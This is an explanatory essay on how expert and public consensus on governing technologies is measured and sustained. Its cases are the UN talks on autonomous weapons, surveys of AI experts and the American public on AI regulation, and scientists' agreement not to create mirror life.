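# Building expert and public consensus on how to govern powerful technologies, and making it last

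## What a consensus on governing a technology is, and what it means for it to last

A consensus on governing a technology is broad agreement about how people should develop, use or restrict it. Expert consensus is agreement among people with specialist knowledge of the technology or its effects, while public consensus is agreement among ordinary citizens, across groups that usually disagree. Either can exist without the other, and governments sometimes reach agreement without either. Scientists, officials and campaigners have tried to build consensus on genetic engineering, research on human embryos, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, several kinds of weapon and, most recently, artificial intelligence.

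They try because the people who make a powerful technology are often not the people it can hurt. A few industrial countries produced refrigerants that thinned the ozone layer over countries that produced none. The people at risk have no vote in the company or state responsible, and often no single body has authority over all the makers. A parliament's laws mostly apply only within its own country. The United Nations General Assembly includes nearly every state, but its resolutions are generally only recommendations, as Ebo and Prizeman note in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (2026), a paper for the UN's disarmament office. A treaty binds only the states that join it. Common rules therefore have to start from some kind of agreement.

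### Facts, risks, principles and rules

People can agree on facts (what the technology does), risks (how likely and how bad the harms are), principles, or rules. A principle is a general statement of what should guide decisions, such as "laboratories should handle dangerous organisms with care", and it leaves open how to apply it. A rule, such as "no laboratory may grow this organism outside a sealed room", is specific enough that an outsider can tell whether somebody followed it.

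The political theorists Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, use slightly different categories: agreement on values, on beliefs about what a policy will do, and on the policy itself. Agreement on risk involves both of the first two, because the likelihood of a harm is a matter of belief, while how bad it would be is partly a matter of values. Experts who give a harm the same probability can therefore still disagree about whether it is worth worrying about.

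Their main example is the Bloomfield Track, a road through protected rainforest in the far north of Australia. Two of the groups in the dispute put the environment first. The "Preservationists" believed that the road damaged the forest and wanted it closed. The "Optimists" wanted it open because they believed that tourism would raise the region's profile and spread concern for it. The two groups shared a principle but favored opposite policies because they disagreed about the facts. A third group, the "Pragmatists", cared most about access for the local community, so they agreed with the Optimists that the road should be open without sharing their priorities. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do without settling the reasons for it.

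Dryzek and Niemeyer also describe a weaker kind of agreement, which they call meta-consensus. People reach meta-consensus on values when each side accepts that the other's values are legitimate, even while ranking them lower. In the road dispute, nobody was hostile to the forest or to the community, before or after they discussed it. People should be able to reach this kind of agreement more often than agreement on a policy, because it requires much less of them.

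### Decision rules

How much agreement is enough? A decision rule fixes the share of participants whose support or silence a text needs before it counts as agreed. The common ones are:

- majority: more than half of those voting say yes;
- large majority: a higher fixed share, often two thirds, says yes;
- no objection: nobody formally objects, and silence counts as assent;
- unanimity: everybody says yes.

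Diplomats usually use "consensus" to mean that no one objects. Ebo and Prizeman explain that a state can join a consensus while disliking parts of the text, and can record its reservations in a separate statement. According to InforMEA, an information portal on environmental treaties, the presiding officer judges whether anyone objects, based on the views that delegates express and a subjective sense of the meeting.

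The decision rule can determine the outcome. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria formally objected to the final draft of the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Delegates debated whether overwhelming support might count as consensus anyway, and the conference's president ruled that it did not. Supporters then took the text to the General Assembly, where voting is allowed. Opinion had probably not shifted much by 2 April, when the treaty passed by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

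A vote with nobody against can also fall short of consensus in the diplomats' sense. At a 2018 UN conference on the illicit trade in small arms, two states objected to paragraphs that mentioned ammunition. The conference voted on those paragraphs and then approved the whole document by 98 votes to none. Ebo and Prizeman do not count this as consensus in the strictest sense, because the disputed paragraphs had gone to a vote.

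Scientists scattered across universities, or the citizens of a country, have no presiding officer, so whoever reports a consensus among them has to choose the threshold and should state it. The jury of twelve citizens that discussed the Bloomfield Track shows why the threshold matters. At the start, none of the five options was the first choice of more than four jurors; by the end, seven favoured closing the road. The jurors had moved towards agreement and reached a majority, but five still preferred something else.

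### Agreeing, and knowing that others agree

The members of a group may all privately hold the same view while each supposes that most of the others do not. Their agreement becomes common knowledge when everyone knows about it, knows that the others know, and so on, which happens only when members can see one another's agreement. Dryzek and Niemeyer suspect that hidden agreement on values is widespread, because psychologists find that people mostly share the same basic values but rank them differently. Partisans then have a motive to hide the overlap by portraying their opponents' values as illegitimate. On this view, one purpose of deliberation (structured discussion in which participants get information, hear opposing views and then give their judgement) is to uncover existing agreement.

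A diplomat can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate how close the delegations are to agreement by counting only the open objections. Under a no-objection rule, one delegation's refusal is enough to stop a text, so others who dislike it can keep quiet and let that delegation take the blame. Ebo and Prizeman observe that opposition then looks isolated when a wider group may share it.

### Four uses of a consensus

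People want consensus for different purposes, and an agreement that serves one of them may be useless for another.

A consensus can serve as evidence. If many specialists examine a question separately and reach the same answer, an outsider has some reason to believe it, though how much is disputed. This works best for questions about facts and risks, and it depends on the specialists having judged for themselves. If they negotiated the wording of a statement until everybody could sign, the statement is weaker evidence of what each of them believes.

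A consensus can help rivals coordinate. A laboratory or a state may be willing to hold back only if its rivals do too, so it needs to know what they have agreed to and that they know it as well. The terms need not be anyone's first choice. UN negotiators use past consensus in a more modest way, copying "agreed language" from earlier documents so that they do not have to negotiate it again.

Consensus is also a source of legitimacy. Dryzek and Niemeyer quote the philosopher Joshua Cohen's test, that an outcome is democratically legitimate only if it could be the object of "free and reasoned agreement among equals". States apply a rougher version of this test to their own security, and many regard a disarmament text adopted over objections as politically weak. Theorists such as Iris Marion Young have objected that appeals to unity and the common good tend to favour the powerful and push aside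 the complaints of marginal groups. If Young is right, agreement confers legitimacy only to the extent that the participants were free to dissent and included the people the decision affects.

Lastly, a visible bloc of supporters gives bargaining strength. In September 2025 Brazil told the UN talks on autonomous weapons, on behalf of 42 countries, that the draft text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Automated Decision Research, which tracks states' positions on these weapons, reported more than 70 supporters in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). But numbers help less where one state's objection can block an agreement. In November 2026 the states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

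### Four tests of durability

Durability is how well an agreement does on four tests. Each needs an observation that could come out either way.

| Test | A pass | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Continued support | Years later, and after changes of government or leadership, about the same share of the group endorses the text, newcomers included | Members withdraw, or reject wording they once accepted |
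| Compliance | Members do what the text asks even when breaking it would pay | Members do what the text forbids, openly or in secret |
| Response to a breach | Other members call the act a breach and impose some cost; the offender denies or excuses it | Other members stay silent or do the same |
| Orderly revision | When knowledge or technology changes, members amend the text by a procedure they accept | The text stands still while practice moves away from it, or each member reinterprets it alone |

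A breach here is an act that breaks an agreed principle or rule. Support is probably the easiest thing to observe, because it is recorded in statements. Agreement has failed to last in parts of nuclear diplomacy, where Ebo and Prizeman report that states now consider a significant share of the language they once accepted by consensus outdated or unacceptable.

Compliance is harder to interpret, because nobody will break an agreement not to do something that nobody can yet do or wants to do. Compliance becomes informative only when someone is tempted to break the agreement. Judging it also requires knowing who agreed. When states settled voluntary guidelines on managing ammunition, Russia and Belarus did not block the text but dissociated themselves from it, and Russia later said that it did not intend to comply. Russia's conduct is therefore poor evidence about whether the states that did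 agree are keeping their word, and better evidence that fewer states agreed than the absence of a vote suggested.

A strict decision rule may win an agreement wide support at the start but make it hard to revise. If one objection can block a text's adoption, one objection can usually block later amendments. The Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked forum in Geneva that works by consensus, has held no substantive negotiations for more than 25 years.

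The philosopher John Rawls distinguished a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side accepts because of the current balance of power, from an agreement that each side supports for its own moral reasons. He expected the truce to break down when power shifted. Dryzek and Niemeyer's account of mediation shows how that could happen. Environmentalists may sign up to "responsible development" because they fear that the alternative is irresponsible development, and they lose that reason if the fear goes away. This is a theoretical prediction, not a measured result, and interests can sustain an agreement for a long time if they stay stable. Still, an observer can ask at the signing what each party would do if its bargaining position improved.

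### A hard case: "meaningful human control"

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without a person intervening. In 2014 the campaign group Article 36 popularized the idea that such weapons must remain under "meaningful human control". In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, the legal scholar Crootof (2016) found that states widely supported the idea but did not agree on what it required. One state might take it to mean that a person must approve every action of the weapon. Another might require only that an operator can watch and veto. A third might consider it enough that a person wrote the program.

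Real delegations later divided on similar lines. By May 2025 the draft in the UN talks included the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the chair asked whether people must exercise direct control while a weapon selects and engages a target. Varella (2025) recorded the answers in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Germany and Austria both backed the wording, but Germany said that people would mostly exercise control before the weapon selected its target, while Austria said that control was always needed, during engagement as well as development. Russia opposed the wording as subjective, yet said that limits on targets, duration and area could amount to human control, provided each state chose its own methods. Germany was arguably closer to Russia than to Austria on the timing of control, though a count of the phrase's supporters would have grouped it with Austria.

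States can interpret a principle differently and still have a consensus on it, but the principle has to rule something out. Almost anyone would reject Crootof's example of an untrained operator who presses a button whenever a red light comes on. States that insist on at least an informed veto share a minimal principle. A state that is satisfied with programming alone has agreed only to the words, because people program every weapon of this kind and its reading would exclude none of them.

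Crootof nonetheless sees a use for the vagueness. States find it easier to accept a broad statement first and work out its content later, as they did with the right to life while differing over abortion and capital punishment. A flexible standard can also adapt to new weapons. Crootof would, however, rule out any reading that weakens the existing laws of war. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, thinks this approach has failed because states are nowhere near agreeing on common measures after a dozen years of argument over "meaningful", even though they generally accept that these weapons could cause serious harm for which nobody would be held responsible. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, however, maintains in *Convergences in state positions on human control* that states agree on much despite using different phrases.

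The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working document of the government experts in these talks, gives the coalition some support because it attaches measures to the phrase. States should limit the types of target and the duration, area and number of attacks, and should ensure that they can deactivate the weapon in time or that it can disable itself. An outsider could check some of these measures more easily than "control". The experts had accepted them only provisionally, on the understanding that nothing was agreed until everything was. But states that disagree about the concept might still agree on the measures, much as the Pragmatists and Optimists agreed on keeping a road open.

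The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. According to another, Turkey put on record its understanding that the report's references to control and human judgement created no new legal standards and did not require constant direct control. If a state now fielded a weapon that picked its own targets for several days unsupervised, a government that reads the text as Austria read the earlier draft could call this a breach, while one that shares Turkey's understanding could deny that the text forbids it. The compliance test would give no clear result, and states would respond by arguing about whether a breach had occurred. Continued support could still look excellent for years, because no state has had to give up its own reading.

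## Measuring how far experts and the public already agree

Researchers can count the positions that governments announce at UN meetings, but they have to ask experts and citizens for their views, because most never state them publicly. The results depend on whom researchers ask, who answers, how the questions are worded, and how the answers are combined.

### Choosing the experts

There is no register of AI experts, so every survey needs its own definition. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) drew its experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, and 1,013 of those living in the United States responded. But someone can present a paper on image recognition without having thought much about regulation. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which put several rounds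 of questions to one panel (the Delphi method), used a definition closer to governance, requiring either two years of work on AI risk or three substantive academic works. Its 272 experts know the subject, but people who think the risks are small are probably less likely to spend two years working on them.

The mix of experts affects the answers. In Pew's sample, 63% of the men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 36% of the women. The overall figure was 56%; with equal numbers of men and women it would have been about 50%. Views also differed by employer, with six in ten university experts having little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in business. McClain and colleagues did not adjust for the makeup of the sample, because nobody knows the true makeup of the field, and they warn that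 the results represent only the people who responded. The Delphi panel was skewed in other ways, since only nine members worked at a frontier AI company (one that builds the most advanced models) and only two listed Africa as their region.

### Averages and splits

Suppose two groups of 100 people rate the statement "companies should need a license to train large AI models". The numbers in this table are made up.

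| Answer | Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 2 | 10 | 75 |
| Somewhat agree | 1 | 80 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Somewhat disagree | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Strongly disagree | −2 | 0 | 25 |
| **Average score** | | **1.0** | **1.0** |
| **Standard deviation** | | **0.45** | **1.73** |

The average answer in both groups is "somewhat agree", though nobody in Group B gave that answer. Group A mildly agrees and nobody in it objects, so the statement would pass under any of the usual decision rules except unanimity. Group B is split into two camps, and the statement would win a two-thirds vote there but fail under a no-objection rule.

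The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the average, shows the difference but not who the 25 opponents are. If they all belong to one political party or work for one kind of employer, the disagreement follows an existing division and will probably be harder to settle. A useful report therefore gives the share of people who chose each answer, including "don't know", and breaks it down by the groups that usually disagree.

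### The 2023 survey of AI safety specialists

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey that researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI ran in April and May 2023. They asked 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do, and 51 answered. AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The respondents rated 50 practices on the same −2 to 2 scale as the table above.

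On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each practice and 4.6% disagreed. About 98% agreed that companies should assess a model's risks before releasing it, test it for dangerous capabilities, commission outside audits and hire outsiders to attack it ("red teaming").

A majority backed every practice but one, which appears to be notifying other AI companies before deploying a powerful model. That practice had the lowest average, 0.4. Only 13.2% disagreed with it, but 28.9% chose "neither" and 15.8% did not know, which leaves about 42% in agreement. This looks more like indifference or uncertainty than a split between supporters and opponents.

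Of the 51 people who replied, 50 (98%) supported outside audits. Even if all 41 people who did not reply had disagreed, a majority of those invited (50 of 92, or 54%) would still have been in favor, though support would no longer have been nearly unanimous.

The same calculation doesn't account for people whom Schuett and colleagues never invited. They chose specialists for their knowledge and roles, and acknowledge that the list was likely biased toward people they knew. About half of the respondents worked at AI companies, and on average these respondents agreed with the practices more than academics did (1.54 against 1.16). They agreed less than academics did with notifying a government before deployment (0.5 against 1.5), but the groups were so small that this difference was not statistically significant.

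The wording of the statements probably matters more than the sample. One popular statement, which averaged 1.6, was that companies should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". It did not specify which capabilities, who would decide, or how long the pause would last. The statements also had no dates, so one respondent could have meant "now" and another "as we approach AGI". Schuett and colleagues suspect that this abstractness raised agreement, and call it "a feature, not a bug" because others can work out the details of practices that already have support. That seems a reasonable way to find a starting point, but nobody had yet asked the experts whether they would agree on specific rules.

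No later survey seems to have put the same 50 statements to a wider sample. Later researchers have asked different experts different questions, and they found less agreement when they asked about priorities. In *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026), specialists broadly agreed that each strategy could work but disagreed about which deserved priority. The researchers had expected them to form opposing camps. Only 54 people took part, although the researchers had contacted 454 directly and asked them to pass the invitation on. The response rate was therefore at most 12%, too low for any of the findings to hold under a worst-case calculation.

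The choice of statements also affects how much agreement a survey finds. Schuett and colleagues took their statements largely from things companies already did or planned and from proposals in the literature. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) used its first round of questions to find the issues on which 29 European experts disagreed most. Neither approach gives an unbiased picture of how much experts agree overall, because nobody has a complete list of governance questions to sample from.

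Experts can also back the same safety practices while disagreeing about the facts. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which calls on a leading AI conference to organize a consensus, concedes "immense disagreement" about AI, with some experts expecting it to replace all human labor by 2027 and others regarding it as a normal technology. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying American and Chinese experts on the risks and the best ways to address them. It predicts contradictory answers with no clear majority, but says some unexpected common ground might turn up.

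A jointly written statement cannot replace such a survey. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a high level of agreement among its contributors, but they are not a representative sample of the field.

### Sampling the public

Sampling the public is easier in one respect, because a census shows what the whole population looks like. The best polls use probability samples, which select people at random, for example from a list of home addresses. Opt-in polls, which take anyone who signs up, are cheaper but can be very inaccurate. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, describes an opt-in poll in which one in five Americans under 30 endorsed the claim that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew repeated the question with a probability sample, the share was 3%.

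Careless and fake respondents are a particular problem when measuring consensus. According to *Pew Research warns AI generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026), they disproportionately pick positive answers. If a survey asks "Do you support this rule?", they make support look higher than it is.

Even in probability samples, most people decline to take part. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* for the 2025 comparison reports that 91% of the panel members selected for the survey answered it, but the response rate was 3% after counting everyone who had refused to join the panel or had dropped out. Pollsters compensate by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, such as people with less education. This works as long as the people who answer think like people of the same age, education and party who don't. The published margin of error doesn't capture this risk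 because it covers only random sampling error.

"The public" in this research is also often the American public. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI, 28% of which covered the United States. It also reports that people tend to be more supportive of AI that helps doctors make diagnoses than of AI used for surveillance. Respondents asked about "AI" in general may therefore have different uses in mind.

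### Where experts and the public meet

Pew put many of the same questions to its experts and to 5,410 US adults in the second half of 2024.

| | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| Expect a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
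| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 57% | 55% |
| Worry more that regulation will be too weak than too strong | 56% | about 60% |

The two groups were far apart on benefits but close together on regulation. The 56% in the last row is a modest majority rather than a consensus, and the question covered only whether regulation would be too weak or too strong. A person who worries that it will be too weak may want protection for jobs, labels on fake videos, or a ban on some kinds of research. The groups' worries also differed in part, with 56% of the public highly concerned about job losses, against 25% of the experts. Both groups were concerned about inaccurate information from AI (66% of the public and 70% of the experts), so rules on that might be a more promising place to look for agreement.

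### American opinion in late 2026

Roser compared five more recent surveys, all from 2026 and all with probability samples, and in each one more Americans viewed AI negatively than positively. In Pew's latest survey, from June, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI (56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans), and 9% were more excited than concerned.

Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's polling institute. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. The parties differed more on environmental harm and competition with other countries. In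 their Associated Press story on the poll, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that about eight in ten adults called human control extremely or very important.

In the weapons talks, states endorsed the phrase "human control" but disagreed about what it required. Americans also broadly support human control, but nobody has shown that they agree on what it means.

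### From a principle to a policy with costs

A respondent can call every item on a list of priorities important. In the AP-NORC poll, about half of adults rated promoting innovation as highly important and eight in ten said the same of human control, so at least three in ten must have said it of both. The poll had no question about what they would do if the two conflicted. Such conflicts become clear when people consider a specific policy, because it requires someone to give something up. People who shared a principle for different reasons then find that they are willing to give up different things, and some find that they had imagined a milder policy.

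In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 91% of Americans said it was important to establish guardrails for AI. Support was nearly as high when the question mentioned a drawback, with 86% saying they would require companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". But slower development is a vague drawback, and respondents may have assumed that it would affect only companies. They were divided when given four options for the pace of development. Thirty percent chose to stop work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. Some of the 47% might also accept a stop, so the share who would tolerate one could be higher than 30%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, another September poll, also found that the public wanted to slow AI development without stopping it.

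An experiment can separate the parts of a policy more cleanly. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed pairs of imaginary proposals to 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Three features varied at random:

- whether the aim was to strengthen safety or innovation;
- whether governments or technology firms would write the rules;
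- whether the rules would be national or international.

Participants had to pick one proposal from each pair, and the researchers compared how often people picked proposals with each feature.

Proposals aimed at safety had a 12-point advantage, so people chose them roughly 56% of the time and proposals aimed at innovation 44%. But in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, so it could not have affected the choice. Correcting for this suggests that people chose safety about 60% of the time when the aims differed. The advantages for government over firms and for international over national rules were only about 3 points each, or roughly 53 to 47 after the same correction.

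The averages hide differences between countries. When Lundgren and Tallberg asked about regulating AI in general, participants in all seven countries supported it. People in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred that governments write the rules, Brazilians slightly preferred firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Participants in every country except the two that lead in AI favored international rules. Chinese participants preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference.

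Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that several governments, especially the American one, are out of step with their citizens. Their results support this conclusion more strongly for safety than for international cooperation. They used quota samples from an online panel, which match the population on age, gender and education but are not the random samples that Roser insists on. Random assignment makes the comparison between proposals trustworthy within the sample, but the sample may still differ from the country's population in other ways. The experiment also made people choose between two attractive aims without mentioning the downsides of either, so support could well be lower for a safety rule that raised prices or eliminated jobs.

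### Wording, attention and party

The answers a poll offers can change how positive the public appears. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% chose, and only 9% gave a positive view of AI. Quinnipiac University Poll asked whether AI would do more good or harm in people's daily lives, with no middle answer, and 34% said more good. A campaigner could accurately report either figure as the share of Americans who are positive about AI. The negative share was almost the same in both polls (52% and 53%). The questions differ in other ways, but one plausible reading is that many people in the middle lean positive if they have to choose.

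Survey results can be hard to compare even when the wording is identical. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes two surveys that asked people whether they agreed with the same statement, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 70% of US voters agreed in 2023, and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. The populations and dates differed, so the gap has several possible explanations.

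Many people have given AI policy little thought and form a view when an interviewer asks. Their answers are sensitive to wording and may change after discussion. Experts can also be asked about things they haven't considered. A quarter of Schuett and colleagues' respondents answered "don't know" about enterprise risk management, a standard corporate practice, apparently because they didn't know the term. High support is also weak evidence of how much people care about a policy, or whether they would change their vote over it.

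People who lack a settled view often adopt their party's. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar gap, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious. Republicans may be following President Trump, who has publicly opposed slowing AI down, or they may already have had different priorities. To find out which, researchers would need to describe the same policy to two random groups and name its political backers to only one of them.

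In Lundgren and Tallberg's study, left-right ideology made no difference to which hypothetical proposals people preferred. But those proposals had no backers, unlike a real bill, which has sponsors and opponents. Since 39% of Americans trust neither party to handle AI well, many voters may not have a party line to follow yet, and opinion could divide further once they do.

### Before writing "experts agree" or "the public wants"

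Researchers should choose their threshold for consensus before they see the data. To write "experts agree", they need a defined group of experts, selected without regard to their opinions, and enough replies that the missing ones could not plausibly reverse the result. They also need to report how many experts disagree and show that the agreement extends across disciplines and employers. The 2023 survey shows that most of the safety and governance specialists invited to take it supported outside audits in principle, but not that most AI researchers do, or that most of the specialists supported any particular rule for audits.

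A claim that "the public wants" something should rest on a probability sample, similar results from differently worded questions, and majorities in the groups that usually disagree. If the claim is about a policy, respondents must also have seen its main drawback and the main alternative. "Americans want the government to keep AI under human control" is well supported as a statement of principle, because support is similar in both parties. Support for "Americans think AI is developing too fast" is a little weaker. The 54% among Republicans might be barely a majority, because the poll's margin of error is 2.9 points for the whole sample and wider for Republicans alone. "Americans want to halt AI development" is unsupported, because only 30% preferred that option. "People around the world want international rules for AI" is also unsupported, because neither American nor Chinese participants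 preferred them.

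## Choosing when to seek agreement

Surveys measure how much people agree at one moment. Anyone who wants more agreement has to decide when to seek it, and the timing affects both how much people know about a technology and how much they would lose by restricting it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that technologies are hard to control at every stage. Early on, a government can still change a technology's course easily, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Companies have by then invested in the technology, and other technologies have come to depend on it, a process Collingridge called entrenchment.

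The dilemma is about control, but a similar one probably applies to consensus. Early on, people may easily accept a restriction because they have little to lose from it, but disagree about whether there is any danger. Later, they can agree on the danger more easily, but some of them now have a reason to oppose the restriction.

Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean, as Liebert and Schmidt (2010) point out in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*. A technology's age is a poor guide. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that compares the dilemma with some forty years of cases, notes that a new technology can have familiar harms, such as a known pollutant, which regulators already understand. The slow and bitter disputes have mostly been about newly discovered ways of causing harm, sometimes from old products. Refrigerants, for example,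 were already in wide use when chemists worked out in the 1970s that they could destroy ozone.

The article puts risks from scientific research in a separate group. People know the least about these risks, because researchers are doing something for the first time, but have unusually strong control over them. Governments fund much of the research and can stop, and the researchers are few and mostly know one another. Mirror life and experiments that make pathogens more dangerous both belong to this group, but scientists have come much closer to agreement about mirror life than about the pathogen experiments.

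### Mirror life: an early warning

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth almost always uses the same form of each. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. None exists, and evolution cannot turn existing life into one, so one could only come from a laboratory.

In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, a short paper published in *Science* in December 2024 with a long technical report, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned that mirror bacteria might evade many of the immune defenses of people, animals and plants, and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They concluded that nobody should create such an organism, even with built-in safeguards, unless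 compelling evidence to the contrary emerged.

Smith (2025), in *Opening remarks* to a workshop on mirror life, traced the worry about it to a 1992 letter in *Science*, which urged anyone thinking of making such life to consider the matter in detail first. The letter seems to have had little effect. The EU, the US and China all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019, according to BBC Science Focus in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026). Having about thirty years in which to act early did not by itself produce an agreement. By 2024 the enabling techniques had advanced, and 38 researchers from ten countries had done the detailed analysis the letter asked for.

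### Who gave something up

Some of the 38 had a long-term goal of creating mirror bacteria, and most of the group at first doubted that the risk was serious. Their conclusion went against some members' own plans, so it is more persuasive than a warning from people with nothing to give up. Kate Adamala, the paper's first author, later said that nearly everyone in the small community interested in making mirror cells had agreed not to, according to a news story that Slashdot reposted as *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*.

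Adamala and colleagues did not give up much by opposing the creation of mirror organisms. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) estimated in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* that such an organism was at least ten years away, or somewhat less with $500 million to $1 billion in spending, and they knew of no researchers trying to make one. Its clearest use would be to manufacture mirror molecules for medicine, but chemists can already make those without a living cell. Adamala and colleagues also recommended no new restrictions on research into mirror molecules and wanted much of the work on synthetic cells to continue, and some of them work in these fields.

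Cuéllar and colleagues contrast mirror life with nuclear weapons. When six governments proposed a UN commission on atomic energy in January 1946, the United States had already used the bomb, and many states were unwilling to give up the option of building one. Under an agreement on mirror life, scientists and states would forgo something that nobody has and few people want.

### How far the agreement has spread

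A biotechnology conference in February 2025 produced a call to prevent the creation of mirror life, and 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed it by April, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. In June, nearly a hundred scientists, ethicists, officials and funders met in Paris. According to the Institut Pasteur, which hosted the meeting, they agreed that nobody should create mirror organisms and that funders should refuse to pay for attempts. UNESCO's bioethics committee also took up the subject, and the World Health Organization published questions and answers on it in February 2026. In March, the UN's scientific advisory board warned that the ability to develop mirror life was growing.

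These endorsements are less independent of one another than they look. Eleven of the *Science* authors form the advisory committee of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit set up to support discussion of the risk. The fund organized the Paris conference with the Institut Pasteur, requested the workshop where Smith spoke, and provides the secretariat for a policy working group at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. David Relman co-wrote both the *Science* paper and the commentary with Cuéllar and Hinderstein. A review by Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety is therefore probably stronger evidence than another conference would be. Cuéllar and colleagues describe the review as independent and report that it supported the key findings.

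The agreement has had some effect on funding. Several American funders have confirmed that they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, while the British funder UKRI has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Governments have moved more slowly. In July 2026 the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady was still proposing a global moratorium as a sensible first step. In November the research organization RAND published *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026), an introduction for officials who might meet the idea in a briefing. Its publication suggests that many officials were still new to the idea. RAND expects that scientists might be able to develop mirror life in 10 to 30 years.

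People outside the core group are also less sure. In October 2025 more than 125 biosafety officers, scientists, ethicists, policy analysts and congressional staff attended a workshop in Washington, mostly online. Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel (2025), in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with "Mirror Life"*, report the results of live polls there:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How risky would it be to create mirror life? | 34% very or extremely, 27% moderately, 3% slightly, 36% don't know |
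| Should research explicitly aimed at creating it be prohibited at this stage? | 27% yes, 31% no, 42% unsure |
| Should governments already be considering regulation? | 80% yes, 6% no, 14% unsure |

Gillum and colleagues nonetheless list among the "points of consensus" that efforts to create self-replicating mirror organisms should not proceed. Unless opinions changed a lot during the day, the polls do not support the claim that participants agreed on this. Some may have opposed creating the organisms but doubted that a formal prohibition was the right tool, and nobody asked them the two questions separately. The polls do show agreement on timing, since four in five participants, including many who could not say how large the risk was, thought that governments should already be considering rules.

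### Where earlier research should stop

Even if everybody agrees not to build a mirror organism, researchers can still make its parts, and each part brings the whole a little closer. Adamala and colleagues proposed stopping well before that point by also preventing anyone from making a full mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. But hardly anybody wants to stop work on individual mirror molecules, some of which are already in medicines.

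The disagreement is about what lies between, especially the mirror ribosome. A ribosome is the part of a cell that assembles proteins. A mirror version might make useful molecules easier to manufacture, but it would also supply one of the hardest components of a mirror cell. In the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the record of a September 2025 US workshop, one participant suggested that making a mirror ribosome might be a red line, while another thought that significant hurdles could remain even after someone had made one. Fady would prefer that nobody made one, but could accept it on the condition that nobody ever put it into a cell.

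Sebastian Oehm, a co-author of the *Science* paper, argues for a line much further back, because "you don't want to draw the line just before the final bad outcome". With a line that close, one small violation is enough to put everyone at risk. Oehm also co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, so a line too far back could presumably hurt the business.

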